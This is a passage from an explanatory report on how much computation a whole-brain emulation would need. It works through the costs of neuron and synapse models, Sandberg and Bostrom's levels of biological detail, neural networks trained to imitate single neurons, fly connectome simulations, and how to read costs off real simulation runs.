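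They tested each model at about 70 spikes per second, using the Euler method with a step of 0.05 milliseconds. They compared the results with those of a more accurate method, which estimates the rate of change four times per step, using a step of 0.0001 milliseconds. After one simulated second, the Izhikevich neuron lagged the accurate run by about one interval between spikes, or roughly 14 milliseconds. The Hodgkin-Huxley neuron's error was negligible. The two models also took about the same processor time, which they consider a better measure than FLOPs.

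This is good evidence that Izhikevich's 13 FLOPs aren't enough to solve his equations accurately, but the test may exaggerate the penalty for a whole brain. The test neurons fired at 70 to 120 Hz, whereas the average neuron in the brain probably fires about once a second or less, and so would reset far less often. An emulation also has to match a neuron rather than the exact solution of an equation. Izhikevich's equations don't describe ion channels directly, and modellers tune them to reproduce spiking. If they tuned the parameters with a coarse time step and kept that step, the distance from the exact solution might not matter. The parameters would then be reliable only at that step, since changing it can change the model's behaviour, as Zanichelli and colleagues warn.

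### Adding the dendrites

All three models treat the neuron as a single point with one voltage. A real dendrite can be at a different voltage from the cell body, and a compartment model allows for this by dividing the cell into pieces. Each piece has its own voltage and channels and exchanges current with its neighbours.

Sandberg and Bostrom write that, to a first approximation, each compartment needs as many operations as a point neuron of the same type. A five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neuron therefore needs about 5 × 1,200 = 6,000 FLOPs per millisecond, ignoring the few extra operations for the current between compartments.

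Modellers base the size of compartments on the dendrite's length constant, the distance over which a steady voltage falls to about 37% of its starting value. A common guideline is a tenth to a twentieth of this length, which gives compartments of roughly 100 to 200 micrometres. Heavily branched dendrites need compartments of 10 micrometres or less. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an accurate model of a neuron's shape needs roughly as many compartments as the neuron has synapses, which can mean thousands per cell. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments are often thought enough to capture the interaction between the cell body and its dendrites.

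### What a synapse model calculates

The simplest synapse model only adds a fixed weight to the receiving neuron's input when a spike arrives. Many models also make each spike's effect rise and fade over milliseconds, as real synaptic currents do. A standard choice is the alpha function, which climbs smoothly to a peak and then decays. More detailed models calculate a conductance, so the current also depends on the receiving neuron's voltage.

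A synapse's strength can also change with recent use. In the Tsodyks-Markram model, each spike uses up some of a synapse's resources, which recover over time, so the synapse weakens during a rapid series of spikes. Other models track the calcium that enters the cell or the states of individual receptor types.

Researchers have published far less about the computing requirements of synapse models than about those of neuron models, as Zanichelli and colleagues note, although synapses often account for most of the total. The example below allows ten FLOPs per update, a round number that is enough for a fading current and one or two further variables. The synapses' contribution to the total is proportional to this number.

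### A brain-sized example

This example assumes a brain of 10^11 neurons with 1,000 outgoing synapses each, an average firing rate of 1 Hz and a simulation time step of 0.1 milliseconds. The brain then has 10^14 synapses. Each receives one spike per second on average, so there are 10^14 synaptic events per second.

A program that recalculates every synapse at every step makes

10^14 synapses × 10^4 steps per second = 10^18 updates per second.

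At ten FLOPs per update, this comes to 10^19 FLOP/s. The program updates each synapse 10,000 times a second, though the average synapse receives only one spike in that time. The firing rate doesn't appear in this calculation, so the evidence that neurons fire slowly greatly reduces the event count but not the computing such a program needs.

The neurons' own equations come on top. One FLOP per neuron per millisecond amounts to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain, so the costs per millisecond convert directly:

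| Neuron model, 0.1 ms step | FLOPs per neuron per millisecond | Neurons alone, FLOP/s | Neurons plus all synapses at every step, FLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire point neuron | 40 | 4 × 10^15 | 1.0 × 10^19 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley point neuron | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 1.0 × 10^19 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | 6,000 | 6 × 10^17 | 1.1 × 10^19 |

The choice of neuron model changes the number of operations needed to simulate the neurons 150-fold but barely changes the total. Even with five compartments per neuron, synapses account for about 94% of the arithmetic, and most of them have no new signal to transmit at any given step.

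### Time-driven and event-driven costs

Sandberg and Bostrom give general formulas for these costs, which they take from a 2007 review of simulation software by Romain Brette and colleagues. For each second of biological time, the cost is of the order of:

time-driven: cU·N/dt + cP·F·N·p

event-driven: (cU + cS + cQ)·F·N·p

- N is the number of neurons, p the number of synapses per neuron, F the average firing rate and dt the time step in seconds.
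- cU is the cost of updating a neuron once.
- cP is the cost of passing one spike across one synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom assume it is smaller than cU.
- cQ is the cost of putting a spike into a queue of future events and taking it out again.
- cS is the cost of working out when the receiving neuron will next fire. Sandberg and Bostrom leave this symbol undefined, but an event-driven program has to make that prediction whenever new input arrives.

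An event-driven program of this kind jumps from one event to the next, so it needs a neuron model, such as leaky integrate-and-fire, whose behaviour between spikes has an exact solution. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons don't fit this approach well because their variables interact continuously.

Sandberg and Bostrom compare the formulas using F = 1 Hz, p = 10,000 and dt = 0.1 milliseconds. A neuron with 10,000 incoming synapses then receives a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so an event-driven program has to update it as often as a time-driven one. They conclude that the two methods are about equally fast. But Zanichelli and colleagues find that event-driven methods reduce the computation by a couple to several orders of magnitude.

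Both conclusions can be right, because the two groups use "time-driven" for different programs. In Brette and colleagues' version, the program updates each neuron once per time step and does work at a synapse only when a spike crosses it, so the step-dependent term in their formula contains N, the number of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues assume a time-driven program that also updates every synapse at every step, so the same term contains N × p, the number of synapses. In their more detailed event-driven estimate, the program still updates neurons at every step but updates synapses only when spikes arrive, which is essentially what Sandberg and Bostrom call time-driven.

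### One variable for a thousand synapses

The program in the formula does not calculate each synapse's current at every step, even though the current lasts for milliseconds after a spike. A program can often skip this work because the neuron's equation uses only the total current, which the program can track directly.

Suppose two synapses are supplying 6 and 4 units of current, and both currents shrink by 10% in a given time. Calculating them separately leaves 5.4 and 3.6, which add up to 9. Adding them at the start gives 10, which shrinks by 10% to the same 9. This works for any number of synapses. If S is the total current and τ_s is the time constant with which every one of these currents fades, the update rule is:

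S_new = S × e^(−dt/τ_s) + the weights of the synapses where spikes have just arrived

The exponential is a fixed number that the program calculates once. Each step takes one multiplication per neuron, and each arriving spike takes one addition. The result is exactly the same as following all 1,000 synapses separately, so the method loses no biological detail. Hardware designers use the same structure. Smith's *Efficient Digital Neurons for Large Scale Cortical Architectures* describes neurons with one stage of exponential decay for the synapses' conductances and another for the membrane voltage.

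In the example, the sums need 10^11 × 10^4 = 10^15 updates per second in place of 10^18. The route from the event count to 10^19 FLOP/s therefore has three parts:

| What the program does | Factor | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handles each synaptic event once | | 10^14 events per second |
| Updates each neuron's total input every 0.1 ms, although a spike arrives only every 1 ms on average | 10 | 10^15 updates per second |
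| Updates each of the neuron's 1,000 synapses separately | 1,000 | 10^18 updates per second |
| Spends ten FLOPs on each update | 10 | 10^19 FLOP/s |

The factor of 1,000 comes from the choice of algorithm wherever the synapses' currents can be added together. The factor of 10 depends on the number of synapses per neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10,000, so spikes arrive at every step on average, this factor disappears, and they find the two methods equal.

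A program can add synaptic currents together only if the synapses share a time course and act on the same compartment. Brains have several types of synapse, some fast and some slow, so the program would need one sum for each type in each compartment, which is still far fewer than one variable per synapse. If the time course is an alpha function, each sum takes two variables. The program can add conductances in the same way if they share a reversal voltage. One important receptor, the NMDA receptor, also responds to the voltage of the receiving cell, but models usually represent this as a multiplier on the conductance, and the program can apply the multiplier once to the whole sum.

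Short-term changes in synaptic strength take a little more computation. In the Tsodyks-Markram model, synapses with different recent histories have different resource pools, so the program can't merge their pools. But each pool refills along a known curve, so the program can update it once per spike and add the resulting current to the sum.

The table below shows how much computing the same brain needs with these methods. We assume one sum per compartment and again count ten FLOPs for each synaptic event. We also count ten for each update of a sum, which is more than a single fading current needs.

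| Neuron model | Every synapse at every step, FLOP/s | Summed currents, synapses updated on events, FLOP/s | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1.0 × 10^19 | 1.5 × 10^16 | about 670 times |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.0 × 10^19 | 1.3 × 10^17 | about 80 times |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | 1.1 × 10^19 | 6.5 × 10^17 | about 16 times |

Now that synapses no longer account for most of the operations, the choice of neuron model matters again, and the total is about 40 times higher for five-compartment neurons than for the simplest point neurons. The reduction for the five-compartment model is also much smaller than the "several orders of magnitude" that Zanichelli and colleagues report for a similar model. It rises to about 150-fold with 10^15 synapses, and to about 1,300-fold if each synapse update also takes 100 FLOPs, which closes most of the gap.

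Some biology makes these reductions impossible. A calcium-based synapse model, for example, may depend on the local voltage at every moment. Sandberg and Bostrom say that electrical synapses and direct connections between some dendrites also require considerably more computation. Modeling dendrites in great detail has a similar effect. With one Hodgkin-Huxley compartment per synapse, the example brain has 10^14 compartments, each with its own voltage to update at every step. At 1,200 FLOPs per compartment per millisecond, the total is 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and adding synaptic currents together barely reduces it.

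### The 2025 estimates for whole brains

Zanichelli and colleagues used Skocik and Long's approach to count the operations needed to simulate the brains of a worm, a fruit fly, a mouse and a human. They did this for two scenarios. The "simplified lower-bound" scenario has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and alpha-function synapses. The "illustrative moderately complex" scenario has five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and Tsodyks-Markram synapses.

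The State of Brain Emulation Report estimates that a single modern graphics processor can do the arithmetic for the worm or the fly, with every neuron and synapse updated at every step. The mouse would need a fairly small cluster of processors. A human brain would need a very large one, but a system such as Colossus, built by the AI company xAI, could do the arithmetic. Its first 100,000 processors had a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 FLOP/s, and the worked example's 10^19 FLOP/s is less than a tenth of that. The report's *Data Repository* holds the data and code behind these estimates.

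The peak figure and the estimates of computing needs are both for 16-bit arithmetic, but Zanichelli and colleagues assume 32-bit variables when estimating memory. The difference could matter with short time steps, when each change in voltage is small. Near 65, a standard 16-bit floating-point number can change only in increments of 0.0625. A program that stored a resting voltage of −65 millivolts in this format would round a change of 0.05 millivolts up to 0.0625 and lose changes below about 0.03. It could avoid most of the problem by storing voltages relative to rest, or by keeping the running values in 32 bits and doing only some of the arithmetic in 16. Still, a machine's 16-bit peak overstates its capacity for this kind of work.

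The estimates cover only the core equations. They leave out software inefficiency, the time processors spend waiting for data, and the computation needed to fit a model to a particular brain before running it. Zanichelli and colleagues think the fitting could take a lot of computation but found too little evidence to estimate how much. Neither scenario includes glia or neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. The researchers also warn that highly detailed neuron models could need hundreds of compartments, so the more complex scenario isn't an upper bound.

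Both scenarios also omit long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synaptic strength thought to underlie learning, so an emulation built this way couldn't form new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom compare a brain emulation without any synaptic change to a severely confused person who can't remember anything new.

The amount of computation that long-term plasticity adds depends heavily on the rule. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if a spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires and weakens if it arrives shortly after. A simple version needs one update when a spike arrives and another when the receiving neuron fires. In the worked example, the firing of the receiving neurons triggers another 10^14 synapse updates per second, or 10^15 FLOP/s at ten FLOPs each, which is less than 1% of the total for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. Such simple rules don't reproduce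 all the effects seen in experiments when spikes come in bursts or at different frequencies. Some models that reproduce more of these effects simulate the calcium entering each synapse. If the program has to update the calcium at every step, it again needs 10^18 synapse updates per second.

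## How much biological detail an emulation needs

Calcium in the synapses is one of many details an emulation might need to include. Sandberg and Bostrom sorted the options into eleven levels of detail, adapting a scheme John Fiala introduced at the 2007 Oxford workshop.

The three coarsest levels leave out individual neurons. Level 1 treats the brain as a set of information-processing modules, level 2 as a map of connected regions, and level 3 as groups of neurons with average activity. Level 4 has individual spiking neurons, usually of the integrate-and-fire type. Level 5 adds ion channels and local voltages, which require compartment models. Level 6 adds the concentrations of small molecules in each compartment, level 7 adds proteins and gene activity, level 8 the states each protein can be in, and level 9 the proteins' locations in the cell. Level 10 follows each molecule, and level 11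 includes quantum interactions.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed for levels 3 to 10:

| Level | Items tracked | FLOPs per item per step | Steps per second | Memory, terabytes | FLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3. Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 50 | 10^15 |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| 5. Ion channels and voltages | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10,000 | 10^22 |
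| 6. Small molecules | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^6 | 10^25 |
| 7. Proteins | 10^19 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^7 | 10^26 |
| 8. Protein states | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^8 | 10^27 |
| 9. Protein locations | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^9 | 10^30 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 |

The last column should equal the items multiplied by the FLOPs and the steps, but at level 4 the product is 10^19, not 10^18. At level 5, the calculation counts the ten steps in each millisecond twice. Sandberg and Bostrom label the 10^3 FLOPs as the cost per millisecond, which is close to Izhikevich's count for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron and already covers those ten steps, but the calculation then multiplies it by steps per second. Multiplying by 1,000 milliseconds instead gives 10^21. With both corrections, going from spiking neurons to ion channels raises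 the cost 100-fold instead of 10,000-fold. Sandberg and Bostrom describe the inputs as order-of-magnitude guesses and "quite debatable", but later writers usually quote the uncorrected figures.

The computing required increases for different reasons at different levels. Level 4 has 100 times as many connections as level 3, updates them ten times as often and does ten times as much arithmetic on each. Level 5 has no more items than level 4, so it needs hardly any more memory, and the extra computing comes from harder equations and shorter time steps. Level 6 has ten times as many compartments as level 5, with 100 substances in each. Levels 7 and 8 each multiply the number of quantities by ten. Level 9 multiplies it by ten again and shortens the time step from 0.1 milliseconds to a microsecond. Most of the increase at level 10 comes from a time step a billion times shorter than level 9's.

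The estimates for levels 6 to 8 also assume that a program recalculates every concentration 10,000 times a second. Ion channels need that speed, but much of a cell's chemistry does not, and gene activity changes over minutes to hours. If ten updates a second were enough for the 10^18 concentrations at level 6, updating them would take 10^22 FLOP/s instead of 10^25.

### When a model can ignore the small parts

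A model can leave out small parts only if they affect the large-scale behaviour in a simple, predictable way. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation. It can arise when processes differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or speed.

In a laser, huge numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field and together produce a few patterns of light, called modes, that grow and fade. Physicists can simulate the modes accurately without following the atoms. A computer's logic operations can likewise be simulated without the underlying electric currents. Turbulent fluids have no such separation between scales, so a program has to simulate the small scales too in order to predict the large-scale flow.

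Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that whole brain emulation is feasible only if there is a cut-off, somewhere between the atom and the whole brain, below which a model can leave out finer detail. They suggest two likely places for it. A model might replace a synapse's detailed chemistry with a simple rule for how the synapse affects signals, or it might track concentrations instead of individual molecules. They think it less likely that a model could treat small columns of cortical neurons as single units.

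Electrically stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's sensory decisions, so a model that tracks only the average activity of large groups of neurons may lose something important. This result doesn't show how much detail the model needs inside each neuron. Concentrations may be too crude a description of the chemistry in dendritic spines, because the spines are so small. In a tenth of a femtolitre (10^-16 litres), a concentration of one micromole per litre is only about 60 molecules, and random reactions among so few can flip a chemical switch that would be stable in a larger volume. A model might still not have to follow each molecule if it reproduced the statistics of this noise.

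Researchers could test for a cut-off by simulating the same tissue at several levels of detail and checking whether adding detail changes the results. Sandberg and Bostrom propose using the most detailed model possible as a standard for judging simpler ones. This comparison would show only whether a simpler model reproduces the detailed model's results, which could themselves be wrong.

### The 2007 workshop poll

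In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, the apparent consensus was that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two others thought that early emulations might need elements from level 8 or 9, even if mature ones could run at level 4 or 5. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what makes one brain different from another, but that level 6 or deeper was probably necessary to include the full effects of ion channels, internal chemical signals and random transmitter release. Other participants put the minimum for an individual brain at level 5.

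AI Impacts lists estimates of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOPS for the levels of detail that workshop participants found most plausible. The poll of participants is weak support for these numbers. Sandberg and Bostrom thank 13 workshop participants by name, including an economist and several philosophers, and the organisers had invited people to discuss how to achieve emulation. The participants gave opinions about an experiment nobody had done. Even if they were right, the computing required for their preferred levels differs by a factor of ten million.

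The amount of detail needed also depends on what the emulation is for. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that shows the full range of normal human behaviour from one that resembles a particular person's brain more than anyone else's. A simplification could preserve the ability to learn and speak but lose an individual's memories.

### Training networks to imitate one neuron

One way to find out how much detail an emulation needs is to build a detailed model of a neuron and look for a simpler one that behaves the same way. Beniaguev, Segev and London did this in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), using a model of a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type of neuron in the cortex. The model reproduced the branching shape of a real cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex and had 12 types of ion channel in each dendritic compartment. They stimulated the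 model's synapses with random spikes and recorded its voltage and output spikes. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict the output from the input, one millisecond at a time.

Ordinary fully connected networks failed, even when deep and wide. A temporal convolutional network, which slides learned filters along the recent history of its input, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels each. It accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage. Its score for spike prediction was 0.991, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike above one without. A score this high can still hide many false alarms, because silent milliseconds vastly outnumber those with spikes. If a neuron fires once a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% adds about one wrong spike per second, as many as the real ones. Some of these false alarms would be real spikes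 predicted slightly too early or late.

Beniaguev and colleagues then removed the NMDA receptors from the detailed model. These receptors' voltage dependence lets nearby synapses amplify one another, and their current lasts for tens of milliseconds. Without them, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units matched the cell about as well, so most of the difficulty had come from the receptors. Some difficulty remained, because the tiny network that imitated an integrate-and-fire neuron still could not match the cell.

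The detail needed also depends on what a researcher wants to predict. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that a two-layer network could predict a pyramidal neuron's output. Earlier studies like this one aimed to reproduce average firing rates, whereas Beniaguev's team tried to predict spikes to the millisecond.

We can estimate the computing a whole-brain emulation needs from the number of adjustable parameters in the model of each neuron. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that the seven-layer network has 9.2 million. If the network uses each parameter once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, it needs about 18 million FLOPs per millisecond, or 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Emulating 10^11 neurons this way would take 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

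This estimate is too high in at least one respect, because most human neurons are cerebellar granule cells, which have few synapses. Imitating only the 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. But the detailed model was of a rat neuron, and human neurons may be harder to imitate. The review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that in simulations, human layer 2 and 3 neurons could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in rat neurons.

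### How the estimate fell a thousandfold

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, imitated the same detailed neuron with a much smaller network. A convolutional network has no memory, so it has to process the recent input again at every step. Their design, ELM, instead keeps a small set of values that fade at different speeds, as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a cell. At each step, a small neural network combines these values with the incoming signals to update them.

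A version called Branch-ELM adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite before passing the sums to the small network. The table shows how many parameters each design and an LSTM (an older kind of network with memory) needed to reach the same standard of spike prediction. The computing figures again assume two FLOPs per parameter per millisecond and 10^11 neurons.

| Imitator | Parameters | FLOPs per neuron per millisecond | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
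| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 9.2 million | 1.8 × 10^7 | 1.8 × 10^21 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5.3 × 10^5 | 5 × 10^19 |
| ELM | 53,000 | 1.1 × 10^5 | 1.1 × 10^19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | 1.6 × 10^4 | 1.6 × 10^18 |

Computing the fading of the 1,278 input signals adds roughly 2,600 FLOPs per millisecond to the ELM versions, which hardly changes the result. The estimated computation needed to imitate the same neuron fell by a factor of about 1,000 between 2020 and 2023.

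Spieler and colleagues also removed parts of their model to see which ones mattered. The model needed between 10 and 20 internal values, far more than the one or two in the usual simple neuron models. It did much worse if it only added its inputs, though simple addition was good enough within a branch. This suggests that a point neuron leaves out something important, but a model can capture the missing part without thousands of compartments. Branch-ELM uses 16,000 FLOPs per millisecond, about as many as 13 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments.

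The saving depends on anatomical information. Branch-ELM performed worse when it grouped inputs that were not neighbours on the real dendrites. An emulation built this way would need a brain scan that showed where each synapse is, as well as which neurons it connects.

### What an imitator's size can and can't show

The size of an imitating network sets an upper limit on the computing needed to reproduce the detailed model's output, at the accuracy achieved and for the kind of input tested. A better design may still lower that limit, and Beniaguev and colleagues note that a much smaller network might exist that their training process failed to find.

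Their warm-up experiment shows how far above the real requirement such a ceiling can be. They first trained a network to imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. The network needed only one hidden unit, but that unit received 80 milliseconds of input from every synapse, which takes 100 × 80 = 8,000 weights and about 16,000 FLOPs per millisecond. The integrate-and-fire equation needs four FLOPs per one-millisecond step, plus an addition when a spike arrives. The network therefore did nearly 4,000 times as much arithmetic as the equation.

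Something similar may be true of the pyramidal cell. The detailed model received one excitatory and one inhibitory input at each of 639 dendritic segments. At 1,200 FLOPs per segment per millisecond, simulating it directly would take about 770,000 FLOPs per millisecond. Multiplying by six, because the cell had 12 types of channel and Hodgkin and Huxley's model had two, gives 4.6 million, or about a quarter of what the convolutional network needed. This is a rough calculation, and the original software may have used shorter time steps. Beniaguev and colleagues report that their network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation, but running times also depend on how well each program suits its hardware.

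Parameter counts can vary for reasons unrelated to biology. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* used its own four-layer version of the convolutional network. This version had 31 million parameters, mainly because it worked in steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1 millisecond. If it used every parameter at every step, it would do about 17 times as much arithmetic as the seven-layer network.

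The popular summary of the result, that one neuron is worth hundreds of artificial ones, has the same weakness. The Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences, where the researchers worked, wrote in its *In the Spotlight* that simulating a cortical neuron took 600 to 900 artificial "point neurons". That number describes the network that succeeded, which had seven layers of 128 units, or 896 in total. The center adds that nobody yet knows how much of this potential complexity the brain uses.

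The real requirement could also be higher than the ceiling. The detailed model may leave out processes that matter in living cells, and small errors could build up when billions of imitators send spikes to one another. Researchers have begun connecting ELM neurons into networks. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026), for example, varies the complexity of each neuron separately from the size of the network. But these networks process sensory input for a task and don't copy the wiring of a brain.

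### Simple models and real spikes

*Predicting Spike Timing of Neocortical Pyramidal Neurons by Simple Threshold Models* (Renaud Jolivet and colleagues, 2006) compares a simple model with recordings from 24 layer 5 neurons in slices of rat cortex, each injected with a fluctuating current. The model smoothed the current and produced a spike whenever the result crossed a threshold that changed over time. It predicted up to 75% of the spikes to within two milliseconds. Some misses were unavoidable, since a real neuron doesn't respond identically each time it receives the same input.

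This is weaker support for level 4 than it appears, because the electrode delivered its current directly to the cell body. In a living brain, signals arrive at thousands of synapses and interact in the dendrites before they reach the cell body. The experiment showed that a simple rule can describe how the cell body turns current into spikes, but it did not test how the dendrites produce that current. Beniaguev's experiment included the dendrites, but it used a simulated neuron. A decisive test would need a living neuron with known input at thousands of separate synapses.

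### A fly brain made of point neurons

Predicting one cell's spikes might not matter much if simple neurons, wired correctly, reproduce what the whole brain does. The fruit fly offers the best test of this so far, because researchers have mapped its complete wiring. Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections in *A Drosophila Computational Brain Model Reveals Sensorimotor Processing* (2024). Every neuron was a leaky integrate-and-fire unit with the same properties. Each connection's strength depended on its number of synapses, and the predicted transmitter determined whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. One adjustable number scaled all the connections. At 40 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, the neurons need only about 5 × 10^9 FLOP/s.

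When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to begin feeding. It also predicted which neurons would activate the feeding muscles, and the researchers confirmed predictions by using light to switch on the corresponding cells in living flies. The model showed how different tastes interact and identified a circuit for grooming the antennae.

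These are impressive results for such a simple model, but they mostly concern which neurons become active after a strong stimulus. The wiring largely determines that, so the tests don't strongly distinguish between simple and detailed neuron models. The model's neurons are silent unless something stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also doesn't learn, and it leaves out electrical synapses, cells that signal without spiking, and the slow chemical signals that make a hungry fly behave differently from a fed one. A fly brain has about 400 synaptic connections per neuron, compared with thousands of synapses in mammals, so it may reveal little about large dendrites.

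Training is another way to fill in the properties of neurons and synapses that the wiring leaves unknown. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network from the wiring of the fly's visual system, again treating neurons as simple points, and trained those properties until the network could detect motion. Its activity agreed with experimental findings for many cell types. But the training relied on knowing what the circuit is for, so the result is weaker evidence about whether researchers could emulate a circuit whose purpose they don't know.

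In their 2025 review, Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, write that whole-brain fly models have reproduced known circuit dynamics, but that models in the field still mostly omit neuromodulation. They recommend collecting detailed data on activity, wiring and molecules from the same individual worms, fish and flies, then finding out which details an accurate model needs. Until someone does this, the fly results are good evidence that point neurons can reproduce some behaviours, but weak evidence that they are enough for an emulation.

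### Do slow processes add much?

Many of the mechanisms that simple models leave out are much slower than spikes. Carlsmith argues that they probably add little to the computing required, because a program can update a slow process less often. If a slow signal also spreads over a wide area, one number can describe it for many cells.

Neuromodulators illustrate the argument. Sandberg and Bostrom count more than 200 known ones and think it very likely that an emulation would also need some that nobody has discovered yet. Many spread through the fluid between cells. Simulations suggest that dopamine released at one synapse is detectable up to 20 micrometres away and has a half-life of about 100 milliseconds. A program could divide the brain into cubes ten micrometres wide and recalculate the concentrations every ten milliseconds. A brain of 1.4 litres contains 1.4 × 10^12 such cubes. (Sandberg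 and Bostrom print 10^18, which would require cubes a hundred times narrower.) With 200 substances and ten FLOPs per update, the cost is

1.4 × 10^12 × 200 × 100 × 10 = 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

That is less than 3% of the 10^19 FLOP/s needed by a program that updates every synapse at every step, but more than 40% of the 6.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s needed for five-compartment neurons with summed synaptic currents. Whether the addition is small therefore depends on how efficient the rest of the program is.

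Waves of calcium travel through networks of glia, and glia can excite or inhibit nearby neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that modelling glia in detail would multiply memory needs by at least ten, but they expect computing needs to grow much less, because glial calcium changes over seconds. Suppose glia have ten times as many variables as the neurons, but the program updates them only a hundredth as often. If each update takes the same arithmetic, glia add 10% to the computing the neurons need.

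Such calculations cover only the computing needed to track the slow process itself. Simulating its effects on the neurons can take much more. For example, a neuromodulator may change how a particular ion channel behaves. A Hodgkin-Huxley model includes that channel's conductance as an adjustable parameter, but a leaky integrate-and-fire model has no such channel. A modeller could try to find an equivalent adjustment to the simpler model. If that failed, the emulation would need Hodgkin-Huxley neurons throughout, raising the computing needed for the neurons 30-fold, from 4 × 10^15 to 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

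We also can't reliably estimate how much computing a process needs if nobody knows how to model it. In the record of the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Jolivet, whose simple threshold model did so well, argues that emulation researchers have overlooked glia. He points out that glia make up 80% of the cells in the cortex. (The share is lower for the whole brain because the cerebellum has so many neurons.) Glia have many functions, change their structure over time and contribute to computation in ways that existing models don't capture. If Jolivet is right, the 10% above is a guess, because there is no model from which to calculate it.

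### The chemistry of learning

Learning is the hardest case because it connects very fast events with very slow ones. A difference in spike timing of less than five milliseconds can change a synapse for years. About 200 chemical species take part in this process, but much of their network may be parallel ways of doing a few basic jobs, such as starting a change and maintaining it. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore think that a few variables per synapse would probably reproduce most of the known effects, though they regard a single weight as too simple.

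If a model did have to include all 200 substances, the computing needed would depend on how often it updated them. With 10^14 synapses and ten FLOPs per substance, one round of updates takes 2 × 10^17 FLOPs. One round per second would need 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a modest addition to a detailed simulation. Steps of 0.1 milliseconds would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, far more than everything else in the simulation. A program could use short steps only at synapses that had just received a spike, but it would have to keep using them there until the reactions slowed.

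The assumed number of substances could also be too low. Cells switch proteins on and off by attaching small chemical groups to them, and a protein with ten attachment sites has 2^10, or 1,024, possible states. If the protein behaved differently in many of these states, a model might have to follow individual protein molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom raise this possibility but don't claim it is true.

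Much of the disagreement over these mechanisms comes from the difference between the compute needed to match the brain's performance on tasks and the compute needed to emulate the brain. Carlsmith estimates the compute needed to match performance, so he can leave out any mechanism whose function a program could perform another way. An emulation of a particular person can leave out fewer mechanisms, because it must reproduce how that person's brain learns and changes. Carlsmith also warns that the experts he interviewed may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than neuroscientists in general.

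The necessary detail also depends on how long the emulation has to run. New neurons take more than a week to develop, so Sandberg and Bostrom think a model could probably leave them out if it only had to be faithful for a few days. Dendrites grow and retract over months, and some synapses appear or disappear within days. An emulation meant to run for years would have to include these changes.

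## What large brain simulations have cost to run

The computing figures so far come from counting the operations in equations and scaling them up to a whole brain. These estimates can be checked against real simulations by timing runs on known machines. The earliest simulation listed by Sandberg and Bostrom, from 1982, had 100 neurons, and simulations have since reached 86 billion.

### Reading a cost off a run

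The calculation needs the machine's nominal capacity (the peak FLOP/s its makers claim for it) and the slowdown factor (the seconds of computer time it takes to simulate one second of brain time):

cost per neuron = nominal capacity × slowdown factor ÷ neurons simulated

Suppose a machine with a nominal capacity of 10^15 FLOP/s takes 100 seconds to simulate one second of activity in a million neurons. That works out to 10^15 × 100 ÷ 10^6 = 10^11 nominal FLOP per neuron per simulated second. Multiplying this figure by the number of neurons in a brain gives the nominal capacity needed to simulate the whole brain in real time, if the figure stays the same at that scale. Dividing by the number of synapses instead of neurons is often better, because simulating synapses can take up most of the computation.

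This figure measures how much of the machine the simulation occupied and for how long, not how many operations the machine performed. A processor that spends 98% of its time waiting for data adds as much to the figure as one that calculates constantly.

The slowdown factor also usually leaves out the time needed to build the network before the simulation starts. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), building a model of the macaque visual cortex took 55 seconds, and simulating each second of its activity then took 15 seconds. Construction takes up most of the total time only when the run is short.

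### Two early cases

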